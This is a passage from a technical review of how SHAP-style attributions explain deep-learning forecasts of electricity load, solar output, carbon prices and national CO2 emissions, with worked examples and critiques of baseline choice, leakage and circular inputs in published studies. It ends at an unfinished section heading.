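# Explaining deep-learning forecasts of energy use and emissions: how far attributions can be trusted

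## Energy and emissions forecasters and the questions put to them

Energy and emissions forecasters estimate future quantities such as electricity demand, the output of solar and wind plants, the price of carbon permits and national carbon dioxide emissions. Many now use deep learning, in which a network of simple numerical units adjusts its weights until its outputs match past data. A trained network can have tens of thousands of weights or many more, and nobody can tell by looking at them why tomorrow's forecast is high. Researchers therefore compute explanations, most often attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each input contributed to a forecast. The best-known method, SHAP, divides the difference between a forecast and a baseline forecast among the inputs. Analysts often use attributions to advise grid operators or governments on what to do.

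### What the models forecast

Load is the total power that customers draw from a grid. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) forecasts France's national load 24 hours ahead. The inputs are the calendar (time of day, day of the week, holidays) and forecasts of temperature and cloud cover. Temperature matters a lot because electric heating and cooling are common in France. Electricity suppliers care most about day-ahead forecasts, which feed into the spot market. The grid operator also needs forecasts for the next few minutes and hours.

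A solar forecaster converts a weather forecast into a power forecast. In *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) did this for a small 16.32-kilowatt plant in Porto. Their inputs were the sunlight, temperature and cloud predicted by a weather model's midnight run, plus the sun's position, the season and the plant's output on the last complete day. From these they forecast the plant's power for every hour of the following day, 25 to 48 hours ahead.

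Carbon prices are a different sort of target because traders set them. Firms in the European Union's emissions trading system must hand in one allowance for every tonne they emit, and they can buy and sell these allowances. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Carbon Price Forecasts Improve Compliance Procurement?*, built a forecaster that uses the last 30 trading days of 16 variables, including past allowance prices, coal, gas, electricity, exchange rates, the days left to the compliance deadline and online search interest. It predicts the closing price on each of the next five trading days.

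Grid carbon intensity is the emissions behind an average kilowatt-hour of electricity. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Day-Ahead Grid Carbon Intensity Forecasting by Joint Modeling*, define it for an hour $t$ as

$$\text{intensity}_t = \frac{\sum_r E_{r,t}\, C_r}{\sum_r E_{r,t}}$$

where $E_{r,t}$ is the electricity from source $r$ in that hour and $C_r$ is the source's emission factor, the emissions that accountants assign to each unit it generates. Their model covers four Australian states. It takes the previous 24 hours of five series (intensity, demand, renewable generation, non-renewable generation, temperature) and returns the next 24 hours of intensity, so that a building manager can, for example, cool an office early while the power is clean. In *EnsembleCI* (2025) the horizon stretches to four days, on 11 regional grids.

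National emissions are reported yearly, so there are few data points. Ghirri, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *Europe's Climate Ambition Under Scrutiny*, collected indicators of energy use, fuel prices, electric vehicle sales, trade and land use for the 27 EU states from 2010 to 2023. This gives 378 country-years, compared with the 35,017 overlapping hourly samples that Zhang and colleagues had for each Australian state. Their network projects CO2 emissions in six sectors of each country up to 2030. The projected EU total for 2030 is 2.36 billion tonnes, 13% below 2024 and about 620 million tonnes above the target.

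Emulators, which are fast models trained to reproduce a simulation's outputs, make the longest-range forecasts. The simulations are integrated assessment models (IAMs) of the economy, energy and climate, which researchers use to project emissions under assumptions about policy. One scenario can take from three minutes to eight hours to run. In *ML-IAM v1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained emulators on 1,120 scenarios from 15 families of IAM. The emulators use 42 inputs, including the carbon price, GDP, population and the cost of each kind of power plant, to predict energy production from six sources and emissions of three gases up to 2100. They take a second or less per scenario. Because the training data are simulations, even a perfect emulator would reproduce the simulations' mistakes.

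### The models and their scores

Most of these forecasts use one of three types of model. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The usual version is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. A transformer processes all the steps together and combines them in proportions that it computes from the data, called attention weights. Some researchers treat these weights as an explanation in themselves. Energy forecasters often choose the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which is designed to take fixed facts (such as the region), inputs known in advance and past observations together.

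Gradient-boosted trees are the usual comparison for deep-learning models, though they are not deep learning themselves. They build many decision trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The trees don't retain information from earlier time steps, so researchers supply past values as extra inputs. They take little compute to train and are hard to outperform. Shin and colleagues needed 51 seconds for the final training of their trees, which had an accuracy score of 0.975, and 17.6 hours for their transformer, which scored 0.985. In Porto, the best neural network and the boosted trees performed equally well.

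A network's weights start at random values, and the training examples usually arrive in random order. The training seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and a different seed produces a slightly different model from the same data.

Researchers then score the model on a held-out test set of cases not used in training. How they choose those cases matters with energy data, because neighbouring hours share the same weather. When Khan and colleagues shuffled the hours before dividing them, their model's error was 11.02% of the plant's capacity. When they kept whole days together, or tested on a later period, it was between 11.6% and 11.7%. Shuffling therefore made the model look slightly more accurate, and Khan and colleagues warn that the difference may be larger in other set-ups. For the IAM emulators, the test cases are regional trajectories, and for 98% of the test scenarios,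 the training or validation data included another region from the same scenario. Shin and colleagues checked for leakage of this general kind and found little effect, but they leave the harder test, on entirely new scenarios, to future work.

The usual score is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is the true value, $\hat y_t$ the forecast and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The average is a very weak baseline for anything that moves slowly. In *Toward Explainable and Policy-Aware AI for Carbon Credit Price Prediction*, Begum, Ullah and Khan (2026) report forecasts of the EU allowance price that scored 0.84, but a random walk, which predicts that the future price will equal today's, scored 0.91. The same forecasts scored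 −0.70 on five-day price changes. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the deviations from the average in the denominator with the random walk's errors. Their R² measured this way is 1.2% at one day and 15.5% at five days. The 15.5% is a better result than the 0.84 because it is an improvement on the random walk.

An attribution for a forecaster that is less accurate than a random walk may describe that forecaster correctly and still be useless to someone who wants to understand the market.

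### One forecast or many, after the fact or by design

A local explanation covers a single forecast. For one hour in Porto, SHAP assigns each of the 21 inputs an amount in kilowatts, and these amounts plus the average forecast add up to the forecast for that hour. Control-room operators want this kind of explanation when a low forecast for tomorrow means they have to decide on reserves.

A global explanation ranks the inputs over many forecasts. Khan and colleagues use the common method of averaging the absolute values of the local attributions over the test set. For a boosted-tree model and 3,609 daytime hours, the average contribution was 2.10 kilowatts for predicted sunlight, 0.55 for the sunlight expected under a cloudless sky, and 0.34 for low cloud. These averages hide seasonal differences, such as low cloud's contribution of 0.45 kilowatts in winter and 0.26 in summer. Because the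 method drops the signs, the ranking also doesn't show whether an input raised or lowered the forecasts.

SHAP is a post-hoc explanation, which researchers compute after training without changing the model. The alternative is a model built to be interpretable. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) forecasts day-ahead load as the sum of separate parts for temperature, recent demand and the daily, weekly and yearly cycles. For one utility in a hot week in June, the temperature part grew in the daytime as temperatures neared 38 °C and shrank on a cooler Sunday. These contributions don't have to be estimated afterwards, because the model adds them up to make its forecast.

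### Three questions

People use explanations of forecasts to answer three different questions, often without noticing which one they are asking: what the model used to make the forecast, which variables go together in the data, and what would change if someone acted, for instance by raising a tax or closing a plant.

Electricity demand and temperature show how much the answers can differ. The two are strongly linked. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) reports that load on the Texas grid, in scaled units, rises from 0.72 at 20 °C to about 1.0 in hot weather. Consider an invented region where the base load is 30 gigawatts and every degree above 20 °C adds one gigawatt. Because hot weather there comes in long spells, a forecaster given today's temperature and yesterday's load can do quite well by repeating yesterday's load and ignoring the temperature.

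The model therefore used only yesterday's load, so a faithful attribution gives temperature a score of zero. A scatter plot of the data would still show temperature and load rising and falling together.

The effect of an intervention is different again. Suppose it has been 35 °C for days and load is 45 gigawatts. Yesterday the grid operator paid some factories to close for the day, which cut load to 43 gigawatts. The model's attribution gives all the credit to yesterday's load, and it forecasts 43 for today. But the factories have reopened and load is back at 45, so lowering that input did not change today's demand. If a subsidy for better air conditioners instead halved the effect of each degree, load would fall to 37.5 gigawatts. The subsidy is not among the model's inputs, so no attribution could have pointed to it.

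When Shin and colleagues applied SHAP to their emulators' CO2 forecasts, the top input for the boosted trees was the previous value of CO2. For the LSTM and transformer, which receive no past outputs, it was the carbon price. The models were trained on the same scenarios and were nearly equally accurate, but their designers had given them different inputs. Shin and colleagues state that the high rank of past emissions reflects how the model was set up, and that SHAP values indicate associations, not causes.

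Other researchers are less careful to separate forecasting from estimating the effects of policy. Ghirri and colleagues measured how strongly their network's outputs respond to small changes in each input. GDP and population had a broad influence, and energy variables also had a clear one. They concluded that the results "confirm the centrality of comprehensive energy policy" for near-term emissions in the EU. That may well be true, but they measured only how the network responds to its inputs. Their paper describes its aim as extrapolating current momentum, not simulating hypothetical interventions, and it gives no estimate of what any policy would do.

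### How common the methods are, and how rarely anyone tests them

Machlev and colleagues (2022) reviewed this field for energy and power systems in general, Baur and colleagues (2024) for load forecasting, and others for buildings and maintenance. *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (Arabzadeh and Frank, 2025) gives the widest count for forecasting, covering load, price and renewable output together.

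The review searched Scopus, ScienceDirect and IEEE Xplore, with Google Scholar as a supplement, for peer-reviewed studies from January 2020 to June 2025. The database search returned 1,264 records, or 1,046 without duplicates. Of these, 155 passed a reading of title and abstract, and 50 made the final sample. A single reviewer did all the screening and, two weeks later, rechecked a random fifth of the records excluded at the title-and-abstract stage. The review scores each study 0, 0.5 or 1 on four scales: how well it explains the model's overall behaviour, whether it tests its local explanations, whether it names a user with a decision to make, and whether the method is practical to run.

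The headline figure is that post-hoc methods, "particularly SHAP", appear in 62% of the studies. It is easy to take this for SHAP's own share, which seems to be lower. The review's tables list an explanation method in 47 rows, and SHAP or a close variant of it appears in 23 of them, or about half. LIME, which varies the inputs around one case and fits a simple model to the results, appears in 13, often alongside SHAP. Attention weights appear in about four. (The categories are a little soft: the review's definitions put attention analysis under post-hoc methods, while its tables describe attention as intrinsic to the model.)

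Fewer than 15% of the studies (at most seven) offer evidence that their explanations are robust, and 23% report how much computation their explanations require. Arabzadeh and Frank write that most papers provide no evidence for the assumption that their explanations are reliable. The number of studies that ran tests may be even smaller, because the scoring guide gives its top mark for local explanations both to studies that test them and to studies whose models are faithful by design.

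These numbers rest on one reviewer's judgement, and the review did not formally assess bias in the studies it covers. It also covers fewer tasks than those described above. It includes one study of carbon trading prices but leaves out grid carbon intensity, national emissions and emulators, which are the forecasts closest to climate policy. For carbon prices, at least, Begum and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2026 from their own reading of the literature, describing the stability of explanations as "essentially untested".

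## How SHAP divides a forecast among its inputs

SHAP takes its rule for sharing credit from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how a team could divide its winnings when each player's usefulness depends on who else is playing. A player's share, called the Shapley value, is the change in the winnings when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the forecast as the winnings.

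Other researchers had already applied Shapley's rule to models when Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing explanation methods, including LIME, all express a forecast as a starting value plus one number for each input. They also proved that Shapley's is the only division of this form that has a short list of desirable properties.

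### The formula and its guarantees

The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all $n$ inputs. $S$, called a coalition, is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, including the empty group. $v(S)$ is the forecast when the model has only the inputs in $S$, so the term in square brackets is the change in the forecast from adding $i$. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ possible orders of adding the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three inputs, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two.

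The formula guarantees that the contributions add up:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(F) - v(\varnothing)$$

The right-hand side is the forecast minus the baseline, which is the forecast when none of the inputs are known. Two inputs that contribute the same amount to every coalition get the same value, and an input that contributes nothing to any coalition gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, that input's value cannot fall.

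These guarantees are weaker than they seem. The attributions would still add up to the right total if an analyst assigned the whole difference to the hour of the day. The proof that there is only one correct division takes $v$ as given, but a network trained on 21 inputs cannot run on five of them, so someone has to decide what to put in place of the other sixteen. Each decision produces a different $v$ and a different set of Shapley values, and the proof applies equally to all of them. The formula also applies whether the forecast is right or wrong, and it does not measure what would happen in the world if someone changed an input.

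### A worked example

A model could forecast a country's power-sector emissions by multiplying electricity demand by carbon intensity. In the reference year, demand was 500 terawatt-hours (TWh) and intensity was 0.4 million tonnes (Mt) per TWh, so emissions were 200 Mt. In the forecast year, demand is 600 TWh and intensity is 0.3 Mt per TWh, so the model forecasts 180 Mt. SHAP attributes the −20 Mt difference to the two inputs. Two inputs give four coalitions, and an input outside a coalition keeps its reference value.

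| Inputs the model knows | Demand (TWh) | Intensity (Mt/TWh) | Emissions (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.4 | 200 |
| Demand | 600 | 0.4 | 240 |
| Intensity | 500 | 0.3 | 150 |
| Both | 600 | 0.3 | 180 |

If demand is added first, emissions go from 200 to 240, a change of +40. If it is added second, they go from 150 to 180, a change of +30. Its Shapley value is the average, +35. Intensity changes emissions by −50 when added first and by −60 when added second, so its Shapley value is −55. The two values add up to −20, the total change from 200 to 180.

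The order matters because the inputs multiply each other. Higher demand alone adds 40 Mt and cleaner power alone saves 50 Mt, a net change of −10 Mt. The other −10 Mt arises because the additional 100 TWh are also cleaner, by 0.1 Mt per TWh. This saving requires both changes, so the Shapley rule gives half to each input. Higher demand adds 40 Mt at the old intensity and 30 Mt at the new one, so the +35 Mt attributed to it isn't its effect in either scenario.

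If the model and the forecast stay the same but the reference year changes to 700 TWh at 0.3 Mt per TWh, or 210 Mt, the difference to explain becomes −30 Mt. Intensity is the same in both years, so it gets 0. Demand has fallen by 100 TWh at 0.3 Mt per TWh, so it gets −30 Mt in whichever order the inputs are added.

With the first reference year, SHAP attributes a rise in emissions to demand growth and a larger fall to cleaner power. With the second, it attributes the entire change to falling demand and none to cleaner power. Both results are arithmetically correct, because SHAP only explains a forecast's difference from the baseline. A statement such as "carbon intensity contributed −55" therefore means very little without the reference year.

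### What to use as a baseline

Most analysts average over a background sample of past cases instead of using a single reference case, so the baseline is the average forecast for the sample. If the background consists of the two reference years above, the baseline is 205 Mt and the attributions are +2.5 for demand and −27.5 for intensity. The +2.5 is the average of +35 against one year and −30 against the other, so its small size does not mean that demand hardly matters.

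A single reference case causes its own problems in energy data, and *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. Forecasters usually rescale each series to have an average of zero, so a reference of zeros explains only the difference from the average. If the reference is an ordinary working day, the holiday input gets an attribution of exactly zero on every ordinary working day, although the model may rely on knowing that it isn't a holiday. The day of the week has no sensible reference, because every day appears equally often and a week of seven Mondays can't occur.

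I would therefore expect a published SHAP plot to state its baseline as routinely as a graph states its units.

### Four ways to compute the values

With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ coalitions, which is about 2.1 million for the 21 inputs of the Porto solar forecaster and about 4.4 trillion for the 42 inputs of the IAM emulators. Software therefore has to take shortcuts, and it also has to fill in values for the inputs missing from each coalition.

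Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average forecast over cases that share the known inputs. This is hard to compute, so they offer two simplifications. The first treats the inputs as independent and draws the missing ones from the background without regard to the known ones. This can produce impossible combinations, and a section below discusses the choice between this marginal sampling and conditional sampling. The second treats the model as linear and fills in the average of each missing input, so that one run replaces many. For the two reference years above, the average inputs are 600 TWh and 0.35 Mt per TWh. Because the model multiplies its inputs, these averages give a baseline of 210 Mt instead of the true average of 205 Mt.

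**KernelSHAP** works with any model, since it only needs to run it. It draws a set of coalitions, fills in the missing inputs from the background, runs the model and averages the results for each coalition. Then it fits a linear regression with one coefficient for each input, which indicates how much the forecast changes when that input is present. Each coalition has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

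With four inputs, the weight is 1/4 for coalitions of one or three and 1/8 for coalitions of two. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the regression to match the baseline and the forecast exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. In the worked example, the changes when each input joins alone are +40 and −50, but the coefficients must add up to −20. The regression gives the closest pair with that sum, +35 and −55.

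The computing time goes into running the model. By default, the SHAP package evaluates $2n + 2048$ coalitions for a forecast with $n$ inputs. With 21 inputs that is 2,090 coalitions, and with 100 background cases the model runs 209,000 times. The package's developers suggest replacing a large background with a single reference value or a few typical cases, which saves time but changes the baseline.

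Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP also keeps only ten inputs by default, whereas the proof requires a regression without any such selection. On a model with 42 inputs, at least 32 will therefore show a contribution of zero, and the rest must still add up to the whole difference. A zero in a recent KernelSHAP plot may come from this setting rather than from the model.

LIME can also fit a weighted linear regression, but its designers chose the weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee showed that with those weights the coefficients are not Shapley values and need not add up to the forecast.

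**DeepSHAP** uses the structure of a neural network. It runs the network on the actual case and on a background case, then compares each unit's values in the two runs. Suppose a unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is −1 in the background case and 3 in the actual case, the output goes from 0 to 3. The input rises by 4 and the output by 3, so the unit's multiplier is 0.75. DeepSHAP multiplies such ratios backwards through the layers to the inputs, and averages the results over the background cases.

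Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the background. The SHAP package's developers recommend 100 to 1,000 cases, because quadrupling the number of cases only halves the error. DeepSHAP assumes that the inputs are independent and that the multipliers for separate parts of the network combine into a good approximation for the whole. Lundberg and Lee give exact solutions for linear parts, units that take a maximum, and units with one input, but not for the products of computed signals that LSTMs and transformers also use.

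Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, applied DeepSHAP to a forecaster for the Texas grid. Their background was 500 training hours chosen to cover all seasons and the full range of temperatures. The forecaster is a weighted average of two networks, with weights of 0.38 and 0.62. They explained each network separately and combined the attributions with the same weights, which is valid because the Shapley value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the Shapley values.

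**Expected gradients** also needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network. A gradient measures how fast the forecast changes as one input changes. The method extends integrated gradients, which moves in a straight line from a single reference case to the actual case, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the change in the input. In the worked example, the gradient of emissions with respect to demand is the carbon intensity, which falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.3 along the line. Its average is 0.35, and 0.35 times 100 TWh is 35 Mt. This result equals the Shapley value for a product of two inputs, but the two can differ for other functions.

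Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single reference case $x'$ with many random ones from the data $D$:

$$\phi_i = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the actual case, $f$ is the model and $\alpha$ is a random position between 0 and 1 on the line. Their reason was again the baseline problem, since integrated gradients with an all-black reference image can never mark a black pixel as important. They report that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations for one reference. For expected gradients, the SHAP package by default takes 200 random samples across the whole background. On synthetic data with correlated inputs, expected gradients scored higher than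 integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, though usually by a small margin. Captum, another software library, lists independent inputs and additive effects as the assumptions of its own version.

**Tree SHAP** applies to gradient-boosted trees and similar models. Because a tree has a limited number of branches, the algorithm can compute exact Shapley values quickly, without drawing coalitions at random. These values still depend on the choice of $v$, and the SHAP package offers two. One fills in missing inputs from a background sample, and its running time grows with the size of the sample. The other instead uses the number of training cases that went down each branch. Since version 0.47, the package has used the first if the user supplies a background sample and the second otherwise. Two analysts can therefore get different attributions for the same trees with the same software if only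 one of them supplies a background sample.

When researchers explain a network with DeepSHAP and boosted trees with Tree SHAP, a difference between the explanations may come from the models, the background data or the approximations.

### From single forecasts to a ranking

Global rankings usually order inputs by average absolute contribution, which can place an input with a small effect every day above one with a large effect on a few days. Suppose a holiday input lowers the forecast by 3 gigawatts on ten days a year and contributes nothing on the others. Its average absolute contribution is 0.08 gigawatts, so it ranks below an input that moves every forecast by 0.1 gigawatts, even though ignoring holidays would cause a grid operator much more trouble.

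A beeswarm plot keeps more of the information. Each input has a row, with one dot per forecast. The dot's horizontal position shows the input's contribution and its colour shows the input's value, so a reader can see, for instance, that a few very cold days account for the largest contributions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends such plots because they keep the size of an effect separate from how often it occurs. By default, SHAP's *beeswarm plot* orders the rows by mean absolute contribution and shows only the top ten inputs. Sorting by the largest single contribution instead moves inputs with rare but large effects to the top.

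In the Texas study, the previous day's load ranked first and air temperature second when contributions were averaged over the whole two-year test period. Abubakkar and colleagues also looked separately at 142 extreme events, which they identified by how far load was from its typical level that month. In these events, temperature ranked first, and its mean absolute contribution was 1.8 times as large as in normal hours. Wind speed rose from seventh to fourth, with contributions 3.2 times as large, and precipitation rose from eighth to sixth. (According to the abstract, temperature dominates under normal operation, but in the results lagged load ranks first and temperature third.) Operators most need an explanation during extreme events, but these events are too few to affect the overall ranking much.

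### Hiding parts of a time series

A forecasting model that takes a week of hourly data has an input for every variable in every hour. Hertel and colleagues forecast a week of load from the previous week, which gives 2,184 inputs. The standard approach, PermutationSHAP, adds the inputs in random order and averages the resulting changes in the forecast. With ten orders, each run forwards and backwards, and 100 background cases, one explanation takes 4,368,000 runs of the model. Because the method draws each hour separately, it can also create nonsensical inputs, such as Friday noon straight after Monday midnight.

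Grouping the hours helps with both problems. TimeSHAP (2021) computes KernelSHAP values for selected time steps and variables, and replaces missing values with a baseline such as the mean. WindowSHAP treats a window of time as one input. Hertel and colleagues built a version of WindowSHAP with one window for each of the past seven days of load and one for each other variable, which makes 13 inputs and 26,000 runs. When a day is missing, they fill in 24 consecutive hours from the training data, so the day is realistic in itself, though it may not fit the days around it.

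SHAPformer, Hertel and colleagues' own model, leaves inputs out instead of filling in replacement values. A transformer computes each time step's attention weight from a score. Setting that score to minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero, so nothing from that step reaches the rest of the network. Masking inputs this way might make an ordinary transformer behave unpredictably, so Hertel and colleagues hid each day and each variable at random, half the time, during training. The trained model can forecast from any subset of its inputs. With the inputs in 13 groups, it runs all 8,192 coalitions and computes the Shapley values without sampling.

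The experiments used hourly load from 2015 to 2019 from TransnetBW, a grid operator in south-west Germany; German electricity prices from 2020 to 2025; and synthetic data with known correct attributions. On the load data, SHAPformer's typical error was 265.9 megawatts, compared with 263.1 for an ordinary transformer and 652.3 for repeating the previous week's load. On prices, it was more accurate than the ordinary transformer. It took two to thirteen times as long to train as the other transformers.

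| Method | Seconds per explanation, load data | Seconds per explanation, synthetic data | Average error in importance, synthetic data (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PermutationSHAP | 484.34 | 1,124.16 | 7.98 |
| KernelSHAP | 136.65 | 252.03 | 11.09 |
| WindowSHAP variant | 3.54 | 7.84 | 5.41 |
| SHAPformer | 0.60 | 21.90 | 1.64 |

SHAPformer is slower on the synthetic data partly because that data has one more input group, which doubles the number of coalitions. The model used there is also larger.

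The accuracy column compares each method's attributions with the correct ones. Hertel and colleagues got these by applying SHAP to the process that generated the data, filling in missing inputs in a way that respects the dependencies between them. SHAPformer learned to do something very similar in training. The other methods explain a different model, the ordinary transformer, and may describe it correctly even where that model learned something other than the true process. PermutationSHAP also used only two random orders for these explanations, because ten would have taken too long. So the result is good evidence that SHAPformer recovers the pattern in the data, but weaker evidence that the other methods misdescribe their model.

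On the real load data, the two transformers were almost equally accurate, but their explanations differed. SHAPformer's most important input was past load, followed by the day of the week and the hour. For the ordinary transformer, the sampling methods attributed much less to past load and more to the calendar. Hertel and colleagues consider both ways of forecasting load reasonable. A utility that wants SHAPformer's explanations must also use its forecasts, because the explanations do not describe any model the utility already runs.

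### Pretrained forecasters

Some recent forecasters, known as time-series foundation models, need no retraining when an input is hidden. They learn from a large and varied collection of series, and users then apply them to new data as they are. They accept histories of any length up to a limit, with or without extra variables, so users can hide an input simply by leaving it out.

Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, tried this with two such models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. They forecast TransnetBW's load for the next 24 hours and tested the models on October 2024 to September 2025. They divided past load into four periods (the last day, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, and everything older) and added temperature, sunlight and a holiday indicator. These seven groups make 128 coalitions.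 To hide older load they shortened the history, and to hide recent load they marked it as missing or deleted the rows. The baseline, with everything hidden, was the average load over roughly the past year.

Chronos-2 had an average error of 156.2 megawatts and TabPFN-TS 163.2. A transformer trained on almost nine years of local data did slightly better, at 150.2, and one trained on a single year did much worse, at 213.4. An explanation took 5.12 seconds for Chronos-2 and 366.84 seconds for TabPFN-TS, which is already slow at forecasting. All the models received weather records reconstructed afterwards instead of real weather forecasts, so their errors would be larger in operation.

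The attributions mostly fit what engineers know about load. Below 15 °C, both models raised the forecast when it was colder than the day before. They also raised it when there was less sun, since rooftop panels then cover less of their owners' demand. For Sundays, TabPFN-TS relied on the holiday indicator, while Chronos-2 took the weekly pattern from past load. The attributions could also help diagnose an error. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas holidays, Chronos-2 forecast too little load. The holiday indicator had raised the forecast, but the low load of the day before, a public holiday, had lowered it.

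Past load received 89% of the total attribution for Chronos-2 and 87% for TabPFN-TS. Yet when Hertel and colleagues ran the models without the three weather and holiday inputs, the average error of Chronos-2 rose 37%, from 156.2 to 214.0 megawatts, and that of TabPFN-TS rose 46%. Weather and holidays received small shares because SHAP measures how far each input moves the forecast from a baseline, here the average load over a year. Past load supplies the daily and weekly cycle, which accounts for most of that movement. Weather and holidays mainly account for how tomorrow will differ from today, so they would probably have a much larger share if the baseline were today's load.

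## When emissions are calculated from the model's own inputs

Statisticians mostly calculate a country's CO2 emissions from records of the fuel it burned, because metering every boiler and exhaust pipe is impossible. A model given the same records as inputs can learn that calculation. Its SHAP values then reflect the calculation, but readers may mistake them for a finding about the economy.

### How national figures are calculated

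Governments follow the 2006 inventory guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In the simplest method, a statistical office multiplies the amount of each fuel burned by that fuel's emission factor and adds up the results:

$$\text{CO}_2 = \sum_f \text{fuel}_f \times \text{factor}_f$$

More detailed methods use national factors or treat sectors and technologies separately, and inventories also add CO2 from processes such as cement making. A fuel's emission factor depends mainly on its carbon content, so it barely changes from year to year. For gasoline it is about 2.3 kilograms of CO2 per litre, according to Natural Resources Canada's *2025 Fuel Consumption Guide* (2025).

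The table below works through the sum for an invented country, with fuel in petajoules (PJ) and rounded emission factors close to the IPCC's default values. The last two columns show SHAP's output for a model that has learned the sum perfectly, with an average year as the background.

| Fuel | Burned (PJ) | Factor (thousand tonnes per PJ) | Emissions (Mt) | Burned in an average year (PJ) | SHAP value (Mt) |
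|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1,000 | 95 | 95 | 1,200 | −19.0 |
| Oil | 2,000 | 73 | 146 | 1,900 | +7.3 |
| Gas | 1,500 | 56 | 84 | 1,300 | +11.2 |
| Total | | | 325 | | −0.5 |

Each SHAP value is the emission factor multiplied by the fuel's difference from the average year. A network only has to learn three emission factors to get an R² close to 1 on this task, and its SHAP values can be calculated directly from those factors and the fuel data. They don't show why the country burned more gas, which may have been because it had a cold winter or closed a coal plant.

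The high R² doesn't show that the model can forecast emissions, either. To predict next year's emissions with it, an analyst first has to forecast next year's fuel use, which is the hard part.

### Thirteen models for Australia

Ghannam (2025), in *An explainable comparative study of statistical, machine learning, deep learning, and hybrid models*, compared thirteen ways of forecasting Australia's annual CO2 emissions. Ghannam trained the models on data from 1982 to 2015 and tested the chosen one on 2016 to 2022. The emissions data came from Our World in Data, which republishes the Global Carbon Project's estimates. Those estimates are based on fuel statistics and national inventories.

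The 22 inputs include coal, gas and oil consumption, which are the main terms of the sum. They also include total greenhouse gas emissions without land use. CO2 is the largest part of that total, so the total is not a driver of CO2. In a companion paper, *Exploring the Key Drivers of CO2 Emissions in Australia* (2025), Ghannam found a rank correlation of 0.996 between total emissions and CO2. That paper's data also included methane and nitrous oxide. Subtracting those two gases from the total leaves CO2 and a small remainder, so CO2 could be calculated almost exactly from the inputs.

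The best scores were close to perfect and came from a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Its R² averaged 0.989 over 30 repeated trials on the years up to 2015 and was 0.96 on 2016 to 2022. None of the listed inputs is a past value, so the forest apparently reconstructed each year's CO2 from that year's energy use and total emissions.

The neural networks all did worse than always predicting the average. The LSTM scored −2.0, and the other three scored between −6.6 and −21.0. With only 34 years of data to learn from, they failed to learn the relationship between inputs and emissions, even though emissions were calculated almost directly from those inputs.

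Ghannam used SHAP on the forest and on XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. In the XGBoost results, total greenhouse gases had an average contribution of 0.00573 (in units of log emissions), gas use had 0.00026, and nearly everything else had zero. The forest's contributions were spread widely, with 0.0125 for energy productivity (GDP per unit of energy), 0.0115 for total greenhouse gases, and 0.0110 for household energy use, which ranked fifth. Ghannam takes this as a sign that the forest combines many drivers, but a training setting probably explains much of it. Only about four randomly picked inputs were available at each branch. The near-copy of the target was usually not among them, so the trees had to use other series that had risen along with emissions.

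The XGBoost contributions are also inconsistent with the model's reported accuracy. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline. The reported errors and R² imply that log emissions typically varied by about 0.16, but contributions totalling roughly 0.006 would give almost the same forecast every year, and a model that did that could not have an R² of 0.96. The published values probably describe a different version of the model from the one in the accuracy table.

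The study then turns the "drivers" into scenarios for 2050, starting from a baseline of 410 Mt. Cutting total energy consumption by 10% lowers emissions by 0.98%, to 406 Mt, and raising energy productivity by 10% lowers them by 1.61%. Ghannam concludes that efficiency measures bring only marginal gains on their own. But if Australia used 10% less energy with the same mix of fuels, it would burn 10% less of each, and its energy emissions would fall by 10%, or about 40 Mt. The study's scenario shows a much smaller drop because it lowers total consumption but leaves the coal, oil and gas columns unchanged, which no real country could do.

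The effect of energy productivity also has opposite signs in the attributions and the scenarios. In the forest's SHAP plot, higher productivity goes with higher forecasts, presumably because productivity and emissions both rose over those decades. In the scenarios, higher productivity lowers emissions, a more sensible direction but one that did not come from the attributions.

### Canadian cars

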